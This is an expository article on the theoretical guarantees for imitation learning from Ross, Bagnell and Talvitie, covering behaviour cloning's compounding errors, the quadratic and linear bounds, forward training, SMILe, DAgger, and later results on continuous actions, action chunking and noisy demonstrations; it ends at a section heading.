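# The agnostic and self-corrective learning guarantees of Ross, Bagnell and Talvitie: what they prove and what they assume

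## What problem do these results address, and what do their terms mean?

Imitation learning trains a program to perform a task by copying an expert, which is a person or another program that already performs it well. Between 2010 and 2017, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Talvitie of Franklin & Marshall College proved guarantees for imitation learners and for a related kind of program, which learns to predict how its environment responds and then plans with the predictions. In both cases, the program's actions affect the inputs it receives next, which violates an assumption made in most statistical learning theory.

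An experiment with the racing game Super Tux Kart shows how the difficulty arises. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a program to steer a kart at fixed speed round a track that floats in space, using only the picture on the screen. While a human player drove, they recorded the joystick position, a number between −1 and 1, for each picture. They then shrank every picture to 25 by 19 pixels and fitted a weighted sum of its colour values (three per pixel, 1,425 in all) to the player's steering.

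A program fitted this way can match the player closely on the player's own laps and still drive badly. If it steers slightly wrong on a bend, the kart drifts towards the edge, and the program sees a picture that rarely appears in the player's laps, because the player kept to the middle. The program has few examples of such pictures, so it steers worse, and the next picture is even less like those in the laps. More laps from the same player help little, because they are all similar and rarely show a kart recovering from the edge.

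The guarantees for ordinary supervised learning (fitting a rule to labelled examples) require the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The usual assumption is that all the inputs are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A program that sorts photographs can roughly meet this assumption, since how it sorts one photograph has no effect on which comes next. A program that steers violates it, because its steering affects the inputs it receives next. The assumption can also fail for programs that don't control any movement. Ross and colleagues tested their method on handwritten words, where the program read one letter at a time and used its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next, so a wrong guess became a misleading input.

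### Policies, costs and experts

A *state* s is the situation at the moment of a decision, and an *action* a is what the learner does in that situation. For the kart, the state is a picture and the action is a joystick position. The picture shows only part of the game's state, but that is enough, because Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that their derivations need only features of the state. A *policy* π is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The *policy class* Π is the set of policies the learner can produce. For the kart, these are all the weighted sums of the 1,425 colour values plus a constant. The *horizon* T is the number of decisions in one run of the task. A lap of the kart track gave about 1,000 data points, so a run of one lap has a horizon of roughly 1,000.

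Each decision carries a *cost* C(s, a) between 0 and 1. The *total cost* of a policy is the expected sum of these costs when the policy makes every decision from the start:

J(π) = E[ C(s₁, a₁) + C(s₂, a₂) + … + C(s_T, a_T) ]

A lower J(π) is better. If a decision that sends the kart off the track counts as 1 and any other counts as 0, J(π) is the expected number of falls per lap, which is the score that Ross and colleagues reported.

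A policy also *induces a state distribution*. Write d_π^t for the distribution of states at decision t when π has made all the decisions before it, and d_π for the average of these distributions over the T decisions. The total cost then has a second form:

J(π) = T × E[ C(s, π(s)) ], with s drawn from d_π

The policy appears twice on the right-hand side. It chooses the action in each state and determines which states occur. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this second effect.

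*Cost-to-go* is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s now and then following some policy π for the remaining decisions. The usual symbol is Q^π(s, a). Take a kart that is close to the edge and pointing outwards. Holding the joystick straight may cost nothing at this decision and make a fall certain at the next, so the immediate cost is 0 while the cost-to-go is at least 1. (Readers who go back to the originals should know that Ross and colleagues in 2011 also used "cost-to-go" for J(π) itself.)

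The *expert*, π⋆, is the policy that the learner tries to imitate. It need not be optimal, and it can be a program. In their Super Mario Bros. experiment, Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and exactly simulate the consequences of each button press.

Demonstrations record the expert's actions but often not the costs, so the learner has to minimise a *surrogate loss* ℓ(s, π) instead, which measures how far π departs from the expert in state s. This may be the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's joystick positions, or the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when their actions differ and 0 when they agree. For some tasks, such as predicting what the expert will do, the surrogate is the true cost. For the kart it clearly isn't, because the same squared difference can be harmless on a wide straight and disastrous at the edge of the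 track.

The simplest way to imitate is to collect the expert's runs once and fit a policy to them. *Behaviour cloning* is the common name for this; *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) applies it to any method that imitates by pure supervised learning, while Ross and colleagues in 2011 spoke of the supervised approach. We can now write down what behaviour cloning minimises next to what we would like to minimise:

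- behaviour cloning: the expected loss ℓ(s, π) with s drawn from d_π⋆, the expert's states
- the real aim: the expected loss ℓ(s, π) with s drawn from d_π, the learner's own states

The two lines differ in a single subscript, but the real aim is much harder to optimise. The expert's distribution is fixed, so one batch of data is enough. The learner's distribution changes with the policy, and since there is no formula for how the game responds, the only way to find out which states a policy reaches is to run it. The real aim is also not, in general, a convex function of the policy (one with a single valley, where any downhill search ends at the lowest point), even when the loss in each state is convex. Behaviour cloning avoids these difficulties by solving the easier problem, but the resulting drop in performance can grow steeply with the horizon.

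### Realisable and agnostic

Suppose a learner's only input is the kart's distance x to the right of the centre line, in metres, and it can produce only rules of the form steering = w·x + b, where 0 means straight ahead and 1 means hard left. An expert steers 0 at the centre, 0.5 at one metre and 1 at two metres. The rule with w = 0.5 and b = 0 reproduces this expert exactly, so the problem is *realisable*, meaning that the class of rules the learner can produce contains a perfect policy.

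Suppose an expert leaves the joystick alone at zero and one metre and steers hard left at two, giving values of 0, 0 and 1. No straight line passes through all three points. With equal weight on the three positions, the line with the lowest squared error is 0.5x − 1/6. Its steering values are −0.17, 0.33 and 0.83, and its mean squared error is 1/18, or about 0.056. More data can't reduce this error, because the class contains only straight lines.

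An *agnostic* result doesn't assume that the class contains a perfect member. It compares the learner with the best member instead, so the guarantee gets weaker as the best member gets worse. If even the best member is very bad, the guarantee can be true but useless. The agnostic case is also called *misspecified*.

The example also shows why the source of the data matters much more in the agnostic case. Suppose the expert never strays beyond one metre, so the demonstrations cover only positions 0 and 1. For the first expert, these two points determine the line, and the learner steers correctly at two metres without any example from there. For the second expert, the same two positions yield a rule that never steers, which has zero training error but drives straight on at two metres.

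The same distinction applies to programs that model their environment. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier methods with good guarantees had to assume that the real system was one of the models under consideration. In one of their tests, on a simulated helicopter, a one-step delay in the controls broke that assumption because no model that uses only the current state can represent the delay.

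### Online learning and regret

The main tool behind these guarantees comes from *online learning*, a branch of theory about repeated decisions. In each round i, the learner commits to a policy π_i, then observes the loss function ℓ_i, which gives the loss of every policy in that round, and incurs the loss ℓ_i(π_i). The loss functions may change arbitrarily from round to round, and an adversary may even choose them, so they need not come from a fixed distribution.

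In such a setting nobody can promise a low loss, so the theory promises something relative. The *average regret* after N rounds is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight:

average regret = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min over π in Π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π), with both sums over i = 1, …, N

A learner is *no-regret* if its average regret goes to zero or below as N grows. In an example with three rounds and a class of two policies, A and B, the learner starts with A and then in each round picks whichever policy has the lower total loss so far, a strategy called Follow-The-Leader.

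| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner's choice | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | B | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | A | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.43 | | 0.50 |

The best fixed choice in hindsight is A, with an average of 0.30, so the average regret is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. Regret can also be negative. A learner that happened to pick B, then A, then A would have averaged 0.20, which is lower than any fixed choice.

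The 0.30 is the *hindsight error* ε_N, the lowest average loss that any one policy in the class achieves over all N rounds. The theory is agnostic because it does not assume that ε_N is small. If ε_N is large, even a learner with no regret does badly, because every fixed policy in the class does badly too.

To apply this to imitation, let each round be a batch of runs. The learner chooses π_i and runs it, and ℓ_i(π) is the average surrogate loss of any policy π on the states that π_i reached. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the best known of the algorithms, has the expert label those states, adds them to all the earlier data and retrains. This is equivalent to Follow-The-Leader. The losses depend on the learner's behaviour, which would invalidate an i.i.d. analysis, but online learning makes no assumption about how the losses are generated.

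"Regret" has more than one meaning in these papers. Ross and Bagnell warned in 2014 that statisticians use it for the gap between a predictor and the best possible predictor, whether or not that predictor is in the class, while in online learning it means the gap to the best fixed choice within the class on one particular sequence. In 2012 they had also used it for the difference in total cost between two policies.

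### What a reduction proves

A *reduction* solves one problem by solving another. For example, you can find the median of a list of numbers by sorting the list and taking the middle entry, so finding the median reduces to sorting. Learners seldom solve a problem exactly, so a reduction between learning problems must also track how error carries over. If the learner reaches a given loss on the simpler problem, its shortfall on the harder one is at most a stated multiple of that loss, perhaps plus some extra terms.

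Ross, Bagnell and Talvitie reduce the problem of acting well over T decisions to the simpler problem of online learning. This is practical because any no-regret algorithm will do, and many already exist. But a reduction does not guarantee that the simpler problem can be solved well. Ross and Bagnell acknowledged this in 2012. Their procedure either finds a good policy or shows that no model in the class fits the collected data, in which case one needs a better class.

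### Learning a policy and learning a model

A learner can learn a policy directly, or it can first learn a *model*, a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For the kart, a model would predict the next picture from the current picture and a joystick position. The *model class* is the set of models the learner can produce. A model doesn't choose actions, so the method also needs a *planner*, a procedure that turns the model into a policy. One way to plan is to simulate many possible futures for each available action and choose the action whose futures turn out best. Each simulated future is a *rollout*, in which the model's prediction at one step becomes its input at the next.

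A policy learner that imitates needs someone to supply the right action. A model learner can instead take an action, observe what happens and use that as the label. But it depends on the planner, and the basic theory assumes that the learner already knows the costs.

The mismatch between training and test inputs occurs on both routes, and for models it takes two forms. A policy that looks good in the model may lead to states that the training data barely covered, where the model is unreliable. Within a rollout, the model also takes its own earlier predictions, including their errors, as input, although its training inputs were all real states.

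The papers, in order, are these:

- Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, learn a policy. They analyse how behaviour cloning fails and propose two algorithms that pass control gradually from the expert to the learner.
- Ross and colleagues, in 2011, learn a policy, with DAgger.
- Ross and Bagnell, in 2012, learn a model and plan with it, in a version of DAgger for *system identification* (the control engineer's term for building a model from observations).
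- Ross and Bagnell, in 2014, learn a policy again, now from cost-to-go instead of mere agreement with the expert. Their algorithms are AggreVaTe and a variant, NRPI, that can do without an expert.
- Talvitie, in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, also from 2014, learns a model and trains it on its own predictions. The evidence is experimental; the paper offers no guarantee.
- Talvitie (2015), in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, learns a model and adapts DAgger to a planner that is far from optimal. The resulting algorithm is DAgger-MC.
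- Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learns a model and joins the two previous ideas in Hallucinated DAgger-MC, this time with a guarantee.

The papers use different conventions. Talvitie uses rewards, which the agent tries to maximise, while Ross and Bagnell use costs. In Talvitie's 2017 paper, T is the depth of a rollout. Both that paper and Ross and Bagnell's 2012 paper let the task run forever and *discount* future costs or rewards, so that each counts for less the later it arrives.

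Talvitie's algorithms learn to predict the environment rather than to imitate an expert. In the 2017 experiments, the optimal policy only supplies useful states for training. The algorithms are still related to DAgger because they share its method and proof. Ross and Bagnell presented their 2012 model-learning algorithm as an extension of DAgger. Talvitie suggested in 2014 that self-generated training inputs might be added to that algorithm, and added them in 2017, adapting the 2012 analysis for the proof. In all these algorithms, the learner acts, adds the resulting data to what it already has, and updates with a no-regret algorithm, and the analysis relates its performance to the hindsight error of the best member of the class. They differ in the label, which is the expert's action in DAgger and the environment's next state in Talvitie's algorithms.

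## Why do small errors grow when a learner copies an expert?

Behaviour cloning minimises its loss on the expert's states, but the learner then has to act in its own. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much damage this mismatch can do, and Ross and colleagues restated the result a year later. Let ε be the learner's expected 0–1 loss on the expert's states, or its chance of disagreeing with the expert there. Then

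J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + T²ε

If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, a learner with this loss would make Tε mistakes per run. The bound has a second factor of T because one mistake may lead to mistakes at every later step. The bound also holds for any surrogate loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss.

To see why the bound holds, imagine running the learner and the expert side by side from the same start, with the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same states. So the chance that they first part ways at decision t is at most ε_t, the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert in the states that the expert reaches at decision t. The proof then assumes the worst, which is that the learner pays 1 at that decision and at every later one, T − t + 1 in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

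T·ε₁ + (T − 1)·ε₂ + … + 1·ε_T

Each multiplier is at most T, and the ε_t add up to Tε because ε is their average, so the sum is at most T × Tε = T²ε. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) reproduces the original proof, which reaches the same sum by tracking the probability that the learner has made no mistake so far.

Early errors also add more to the sum than late ones. The sum is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half the bound, if the learner is equally likely to err at every decision, and the full T²ε if it errs only at the first.

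### Two examples that reach quadratic growth

Ross and Bagnell gave an imitation problem in which the cloned policy has a total cost of (1 − εT)·J(π⋆) + T²ε. The policy errs only at the first decision, with probability εT, and if it errs, it incurs a cost of 1 at every decision. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and an expert that has zero cost, one run in ten starts with an error and costs 100. The policy's average cost is therefore 10, which equals T²ε, even though it agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's states.

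The other example is older. Kääriäinen presented it at a workshop in 2006, and Ross and colleagues report it. A learner predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next. In training it always receives the correct previous output, and it errs at a rate of ε. At test time it receives its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes over T outputs can be

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

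A sequence of bits in which each bit determines the next produces this formula. Suppose the learner gets the rule wrong with probability ε at each step. A wrong bit then makes the next bit wrong too, until a second mistake cancels the first. The chance that bit t is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and adding this up over T bits gives the formula.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner makes about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if errors did not compound. The chance of a mistake rises from 1% on the first bit to 43% on the hundredth. The bound allows 100 mistakes at these values, so the example is not the worst case. The chance of a wrong bit never exceeds one half, because slips can cancel. When ε is very small, cancellation hardly matters and the number of mistakes is close to T²ε/2.

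The kart program from the previous section behaved as these examples would suggest, falling off the track three or four times a lap. Bagnell's (2015) tutorial, *An Invitation to Imitation*, rules out the more ordinary explanations. The program had not overfitted, because its errors on laps held back from training were close to its errors in training. A weighted sum of colour values was also rich enough for the task.

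### Handing over one decision at a time

A better bound is available if the learner's loss is low on its own states. Ross and colleagues proved it in a form that applies to any policy, however the learner came by it. It needs one more quantity, the *recoverability constant* u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In the notation of cost-to-go, u has to satisfy

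Q^π⋆(s, a) − Q^π⋆(s, π⋆(s)) ≤ u

for every action a, at every decision, in every state s that the learner can reach. If ε is now the learner's expected 0–1 loss on the states that the learner itself visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε

The proof compares the learner with the expert through a chain of hybrid policies. Take a task with three decisions and write E for a decision that the expert makes and L for one that the learner makes. The chain is EEE, LEE, LLE, LLL. The gap between the learner and the expert is the sum of the gaps between neighbours in the chain:

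J(LLL) − J(EEE) = [J(LEE) − J(EEE)] + [J(LLE) − J(LEE)] + [J(LLL) − J(LLE)]

All the intermediate terms cancel, so this is true whatever the costs are. In the middle bracket, the learner makes the first decision in both LLE and LEE, so both arrive at the second decision with the learner's own distribution of states. The expert makes the third decision in both, so they differ only in who makes the second. Where the learner and the expert agree, the two policies have the same expected cost. Where they disagree, the gap is at most u, by the definition of u. The middle bracket is therefore at most u times the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert at decision 2, on its own states. The same holds for the other brackets. The chances of disagreement across all T brackets add up to Tε, so the total is at most uTε.

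The chain can also be run in the other order, with the expert acting first: EEE, EEL, ELL, LLL. Each pair of neighbours then differs in one decision, made in a state the expert has reached, and behaviour cloning measures its loss on those states. But the learner now finishes the run, so the harm from a wrong action depends on how well the learner recovers. The cloning data doesn't limit that harm, so the only limit is the length of the run, and putting T in place of u gives T²ε again. The quadratic bound and the uTε bound therefore come from the same sum, but differ in whose states supply the loss and who has to recover from the mistake.

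The two bounds also use different values of ε, which can be far apart. Suppose a road has a grass verge, and every decision made on the grass has a cost of 1. The expert stays on the road, and would steer straight back if it found itself on the grass. The learner has copied the expert well, but at each decision on the road it swerves onto the grass with probability 0.001. No demonstration contained any grass, so the learner then keeps driving on it. In this example u = 1, because the expert would make only one decision on the grass after a wrong action. Over 100 decisions, the learner makes an average of 4.8 on the grass.

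The learner's loss is 0.001 on the expert's states but about 0.049 on its own, because it disagrees with the expert every time it is on the grass. With ε = 0.049, the bound uTε is 4.9, just above the true cost. With ε = 0.001, it is 0.1, far below the true cost. This example therefore shows that Attia and Dayan's version of the theorem, which uses the loss on the expert's states, cannot be right.

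### What makes u large or small

The value of u depends mostly on the environment and the expert. In Super Tux Kart, the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. If a fall has a cost of 1, one bad turn of the joystick adds about 1 to the total cost, and the expert then drives on as before. In Super Mario Bros., a fall into a gap ends the stage, and Mario loses all the remaining distance. When a mistake can't be undone, u is of order T, and uTε is no better than T²ε.

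Ross and colleagues name three cases in which u stays small. If the cost is itself disagreement with the expert, then u is at most 1, because an expert that takes over never disagrees with itself. If the expert can return within a few steps to the states it would have been in anyway, u is a constant that does not grow with T. The third case makes the idea of recovery more exact. Suppose that under the expert's control the system forgets its past at an exponential rate δ, so that the influence of an earlier state shrinks by a factor of e^(−δ) per decision (probabilists call this *rapid mixing*). The lingering effects of one mistake then form a geometric series, and u is of order

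1 / (1 − e^(−δ))

For δ = 0.5 this is about 2.5. For δ = 0.01 it is about 100, so a slow-mixing system with a horizon of 100 is hardly better than one that never recovers.

If T = 100 and ε = 0.001 again, but the loss is now measured on the learner's own states, the learner's extra cost is at most 0.2 when u = 2. When u = 100, it is at most 10, the same as the cloning bound.

Behaviour cloning can still fail when u is small, meaning that the expert could easily recover from a learner's mistake. In the Mario experiment, the cloned program often left Mario stuck against an obstacle that he needed to jump over. The expert had no trouble freeing Mario when it took control, but in its own runs it always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed the program what to do next to one.

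Bagnell suggests reading T in the quadratic bound as an *effective* horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than the number of decisions. This is the right reading for long tasks. A driver makes thousands of decisions, but if the consequences of a swerve die out after 20 of them, the swerve adds at most about 20 to the total error. For a cloned policy, though, the consequences have to die out while the learner is driving.

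### Forward training and SMILe

The uTε bound gives a target but no method for reaching it, since a learner can't collect data on the states its policy visits before it has a policy. The two algorithms in Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper address this by gradually shifting control from the expert to the learner.

*Forward training* follows the chain of hybrids literally. It trains a separate policy for each decision:

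1. Let the expert make decision 1 in many runs, and train policy π₁ on the resulting states and actions.
2. Start new runs in which π₁ makes decision 1 and the expert takes over. Record the states at decision 2 with the expert's actions there, and train π₂ on them.
3. Continue in this way. To train π_t, let π₁ to π_{t−1} make the first t − 1 decisions and record what the expert does at decision t.

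Each policy trains on the same distribution of states it will meet in use, because the policies before it no longer change. If the earlier policies tend to drift left, π_t trains on states on the left and learns how the expert corrects for them. The average training loss is therefore also the average loss on the learner's own states, so the uTε bound applies directly.

This method trains T policies in T rounds, and it can't stop early because the expert still makes the remaining decisions until the last round. Each run supplies only one example to the policy in training, so if each policy needs 1,000 examples, training all the policies for a 1,000-decision lap of the kart track takes a million runs. Each policy also learns separately, although steering at decision 300 is surely much like steering at decision 301. If a task has no fixed length, the number of policies to train is unknown.

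*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) produces a single policy that applies at every decision, at the cost of making it random. It adapts SEARN, an earlier algorithm by Daumé and colleagues for predicting structured outputs such as sentences. SMILe starts with a policy π₀ that always does what the expert says. In round n it runs the current policy π_{n−1}, asks the expert for the right action in each state visited, and trains a new policy π̂_n on these examples. It then moves a little probability from the expert to the new policy:

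π_n = π_{n−1} + α(1 − α)^(n−1) · (π̂_n − π₀)

At each decision, SMILe randomly picks which policy in this mixture acts. With α = 0.1, the expert acts 90% of the time after one round, 81% after two and 12% after 20. When training ends, SMILe removes the expert and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1.

The argument for SMILe is that small steps hardly change which states the learner visits. If α is much smaller than 1/T, the newest policy will rarely act more than once in a run, so the states it trained on are nearly the ones it will meet. Ross and Bagnell showed that with α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T, the extra cost is of order T(A + ε̃) + 1. Here ε̃ is a weighted average of the successive policies' training losses, and A measures how much the total cost rises when a newly trained policy replaces the current mixture for one decision. The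 extra cost grows near-linearly in T only when A is small, so SMILe, like forward training, depends on mistakes being recoverable.

SMILe can stop after any round and still return a usable policy, but its guarantee requires on the order of T² log T rounds. At T = 1,000, that is nearly 7 million rounds. With one lap per round and the experiment's five decisions a second, the driving would take more than 40 years. SEARN requires even more rounds, on the order of T³ log T. In the kart experiment, Ross and colleagues ran SMILe with α = 0.1 for only 20 rounds, far from the theorem's conditions. The resulting policy did better than cloning but still fell off the track about twice a lap. They attribute this partly to the policy's randomness, since the mixture keeps its weak early members and sometimes uses one of them to steer. DAgger, covered in the next section, replaces the mixture with one policy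 trained on the data from every round.

### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

The bounds so far count disagreements, which makes sense for actions like pressing buttons. But a joystick position is a number, and a learner that outputs 0.3301 where the expert chose 0.33 counts as disagreeing. If the learner is slightly off like this at nearly every step, its 0–1 loss is about 1. The quadratic bound then limits the extra cost to at most T², which is useless because the total cost can't exceed T.

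In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie show that more data doesn't reduce the expected 0–1 loss of a learner that sees n exact samples of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 1. The loss is 1 for every n, even though the learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n. Later results, discussed in the section on asking the expert, remove most of the dependence on T by training with the logarithmic loss, but the same objection applies to them. Rounding the actions to a grid would make agreement with the expert possible again, but it introduces errors that can themselves compound.

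One can instead measure *how far* the learner's action is from the expert's. The chain of hybrids with the expert first still works if changing an action changes the learner's cost-to-go by at most L times the size of that change. The learner's extra cost is then at most L times the sum of its action errors on the expert's states. This bound is useful only if L stays moderate as T grows, which it doesn't in the seemingly harmless problems below.

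They look harmless because they are *stable*. Suppose two runs of the same system start from different states and receive different actions. The system is stable, in the sense that the paper uses, if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that the distance between the two states after t steps is at most

Cρ^t × (initial distance) + C × Σ ρ^(t−k) × (difference between the actions at step k), summed over k = 1, …, t

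So the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. With ρ = 0.9, about a third of it is left after ten steps. The system is *open-loop* stable if this happens when nobody adjusts the actions in response to the state. It is *closed-loop* stable if this happens when the expert is in control and something disturbs the expert's actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems that are stable in both senses, with smooth dynamics and a smooth, deterministic expert. The learner does not know the dynamics and sees only n of the expert's runs. Some learning algorithm achieves a small error on the expert's states for every problem in the family; call this error ε_n. But any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy will, on at least one problem in the family, have an extra cost of at least a constant times

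min{ 1.05^T · ε_n , 1/(ML²) }

A policy is *simple* if it has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state. L bounds how steeply the average action changes, and M bounds how sharply it bends. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at T = 100 and more than 17,000 at T = 200. A second theorem shows that the probability of the large errors does not shrink as n or T grows, so they aren't limited to a few rare runs.

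The construction has two possible systems, each with its own expert, and two important state coordinates. The expert's runs show only how to respond to the second coordinate, where the two systems are identical. A learner that matches the expert there still has to choose its response to the first coordinate, a single number k. In one version of the construction, the first coordinate is multiplied at every step by 1.5 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.875 in system 2. To keep it from growing, k has to lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1 and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. These ranges don't overlap, so for any k the first coordinate grows exponentially in at least one system once a small error makes it nonzero. That error comes from a separate region of the state space, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate to within about ε_n.

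Taking no action would be safe in both systems. Without any action, the interaction between the two coordinates keeps the first one in check, but copying the expert's response to the second coordinate cancels that interaction. In a simulation of the construction, training ordinary behaviour cloning for longer lowered its validation loss but worsened its performance, and choosing actions at random performed better than every trained policy.

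The lower bound holds however the algorithm uses the data, so it covers behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning, and methods that infer the expert's goals, as long as they do not interact further with the system. Even knowing the cost function does not help, though knowing the dynamics would, because the learner could then consider only policies that are stable in the true system.

Earlier, a small u kept small errors from growing. The expert also recovers quickly here, because the systems are closed-loop stable, so the chain of hybrids with the learner first still gives a good bound for a learner whose action errors are small on its *own* states. But the expert's runs contain no information about the first coordinate, so a learner trained only on them can't keep those errors small except by luck.

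The result also depends on the policy being simple. In one example, the environment multiplies a number x by either +1.5 or −1.5 at each step, then adds the learner's action. The sign is fixed, but the learner doesn't know it. A smooth policy without memory fails for one sign or the other, but a policy that alternates between −1.5x and +1.5x brings x to zero within two steps for either sign. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a policy can avoid the failure in their main construction if any one of the three restrictions (smoothness, uniform randomness or lack of memory) is dropped.

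If the dynamics are stable only while the expert is in control, no such escape exists in general. For a family of problems of this kind, the paper proves that *every* algorithm that learns from the expert's runs alone has an extra cost of at least a constant times the smaller of 2^T·ε_n and 1, with no restriction on the policy it returns. If ε_n is 0.001, the first term passes 1 after ten steps. (The number of state coordinates has to grow with T, but only logarithmically.)

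Behaviour cloning's error grows only linearly in T if the expert stabilises the system, the expert and the learned policy are both smooth, and the expert's states at each step are spread out, with a smooth probability density over a region that contains nearly all of them. In the hard construction, however, the expert's states all lie on a line near the origin, so the training data don't cover the direction in which the learner's errors will grow.

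### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) follow up both halves of this result in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They analyse two practices already common in robotics, neither of which requires repeated rounds with the expert.

For systems that are open-loop stable, meaning stable even when the policy doesn't react to their state, the remedy is *action chunking*. The policy observes the state, chooses its next ℓ actions, and carries them all out before observing again. An earlier error fades while the chunk runs, and by the time the policy reacts, the error has shrunk by more than the reaction can magnify it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunk is long enough, the learner's error over a whole run is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, and the constant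 doesn't depend on T. The errors here are squared distances from the expert's states and actions. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy.

Besides open-loop stability, the theorem requires that every policy's output change at a bounded rate as the state changes, and that a stable pair of policy and simulated dynamics could have generated the chunks. The simulated dynamics need not resemble the real ones. The condition on the chunks is the greater concern, because ordinary training does not explicitly enforce it and the paper leaves open how to do so.

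Executing the whole chunk matters, because a policy that predicts 16 actions but replans after the first still reacts at every step, and the exponential lower bound still applies. Consistent with this, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate in experiments on a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations. Naive chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable. Many robot arms satisfy this stability condition, because the policy only issues target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them.

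When the system is stable only with the expert in control, the lower bound shows that no method can fix the problem without changing the data, so Zhang and colleagues change how the data is collected. In about half of the runs, they add random noise of size σ to each of the expert's actions before it takes effect, but record the action the expert intended. The learner trains once on all the runs. If the expert, the dynamics and the learned policy are all smooth, and the expert makes the system stable, the error over a run is at most of order T/σ² times the training error on the mixed data. The size of the noise has a limit, but that limit doesn't depend on how well the learner has trained.

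Adding noise to the expert's actions works because the noise enters the system the same way a learner's mistakes do. It pushes the state furthest in the directions where a mistake would grow fastest, so the demonstrations show most clearly how the expert recovers in those directions. The data need not cover every direction. Clean runs are also necessary because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system, and a learner that trains only on noisy runs can have an error of order σ⁴ that no amount of data removes. It also matters that the labels are the expert's intended actions. When Zhang and colleagues used the noisy actions as labels on HalfCheetah, performance collapsed.

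When enough noise was added to the expert's controls and the intended actions were used as labels, cloning matched methods that repeatedly return to the expert, such as DAgger, on HalfCheetah. It was more reliable than those methods on the harder Humanoid task. This approach has restrictive assumptions too, but they differ from those of chunking. It assumes smoothness, for example, which is violated when contact with a hard surface makes a system's behaviour jump. Someone also has to perform the task while noise disturbs the controls, which Zhang and colleagues caution may be undesirable for very dexterous robots.

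## What does DAgger guarantee against the expert?

The uTε bound needs a policy with a low loss on the states that the policy itself visits. DAgger searches for one by letting the learner drive while the expert labels the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues set out the algorithm in these steps, where π̂_i is the learned policy at the start of round i:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁ in the class.
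2. In round i, run the policy π_i = β_i·π⋆ + (1 − β_i)·π̂_i. At each decision the expert acts with probability β_i, and otherwise the learned policy acts.
3. For every state visited, record the action that the expert would take there.
4. Add these pairs to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train π̂_{i+1} on all of D.
6. After N rounds of steps 2 to 5, return whichever learned policy does best on validation runs.

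In the kart experiment the human drove the whole first lap (β₁ = 1), so the first trained policy was the cloned one. In round 2 that policy drove alone and could still drift towards the edge. Bagnell says the human kept giving a preferred steering angle, which the program stored but did not act on. The second lap could therefore supply pictures from near the edge with the right steering for each, which the first lap lacked. The program then refitted its weights to both laps together, so it learned about the edge without losing what it had learned about the middle of the track.

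The result is a single deterministic policy, unlike SMILe's mixture, and early policies affect it only through the states they visited.

### The loss that each round defines

Recall that round i scores a policy by its expected surrogate loss on the states that the policy running in that round visits:

ℓ_i(π) = E[ ℓ(s, π) ], with s drawn from d_{π_i}

Every policy in the class has a loss in every round, whether or not it was the one driving, because the expert's labels allow us to score any policy on the recorded states. Suppose the class contains only three policies, A, B and C, and the expert never drives. The entries are made-up losses:

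| States visited by | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (round 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B (round 2) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C (round 3) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The learner starts with policy A. On A's states, B has the lowest loss, so retraining picks B. But B reaches states that A never visited, and its loss on its own states is 0.4. After two rounds, C has the lowest total loss, so the learner uses C in round 3.

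The hindsight error ε_N is the smallest column average, here 0.17 for C. It depends on the whole run, since different drivers would have produced different rows. The learner's losses lie on the diagonal (0.5, 0.4 and 0.2) and average 0.37, so its average regret is 0.20.

### From low regret to one good policy

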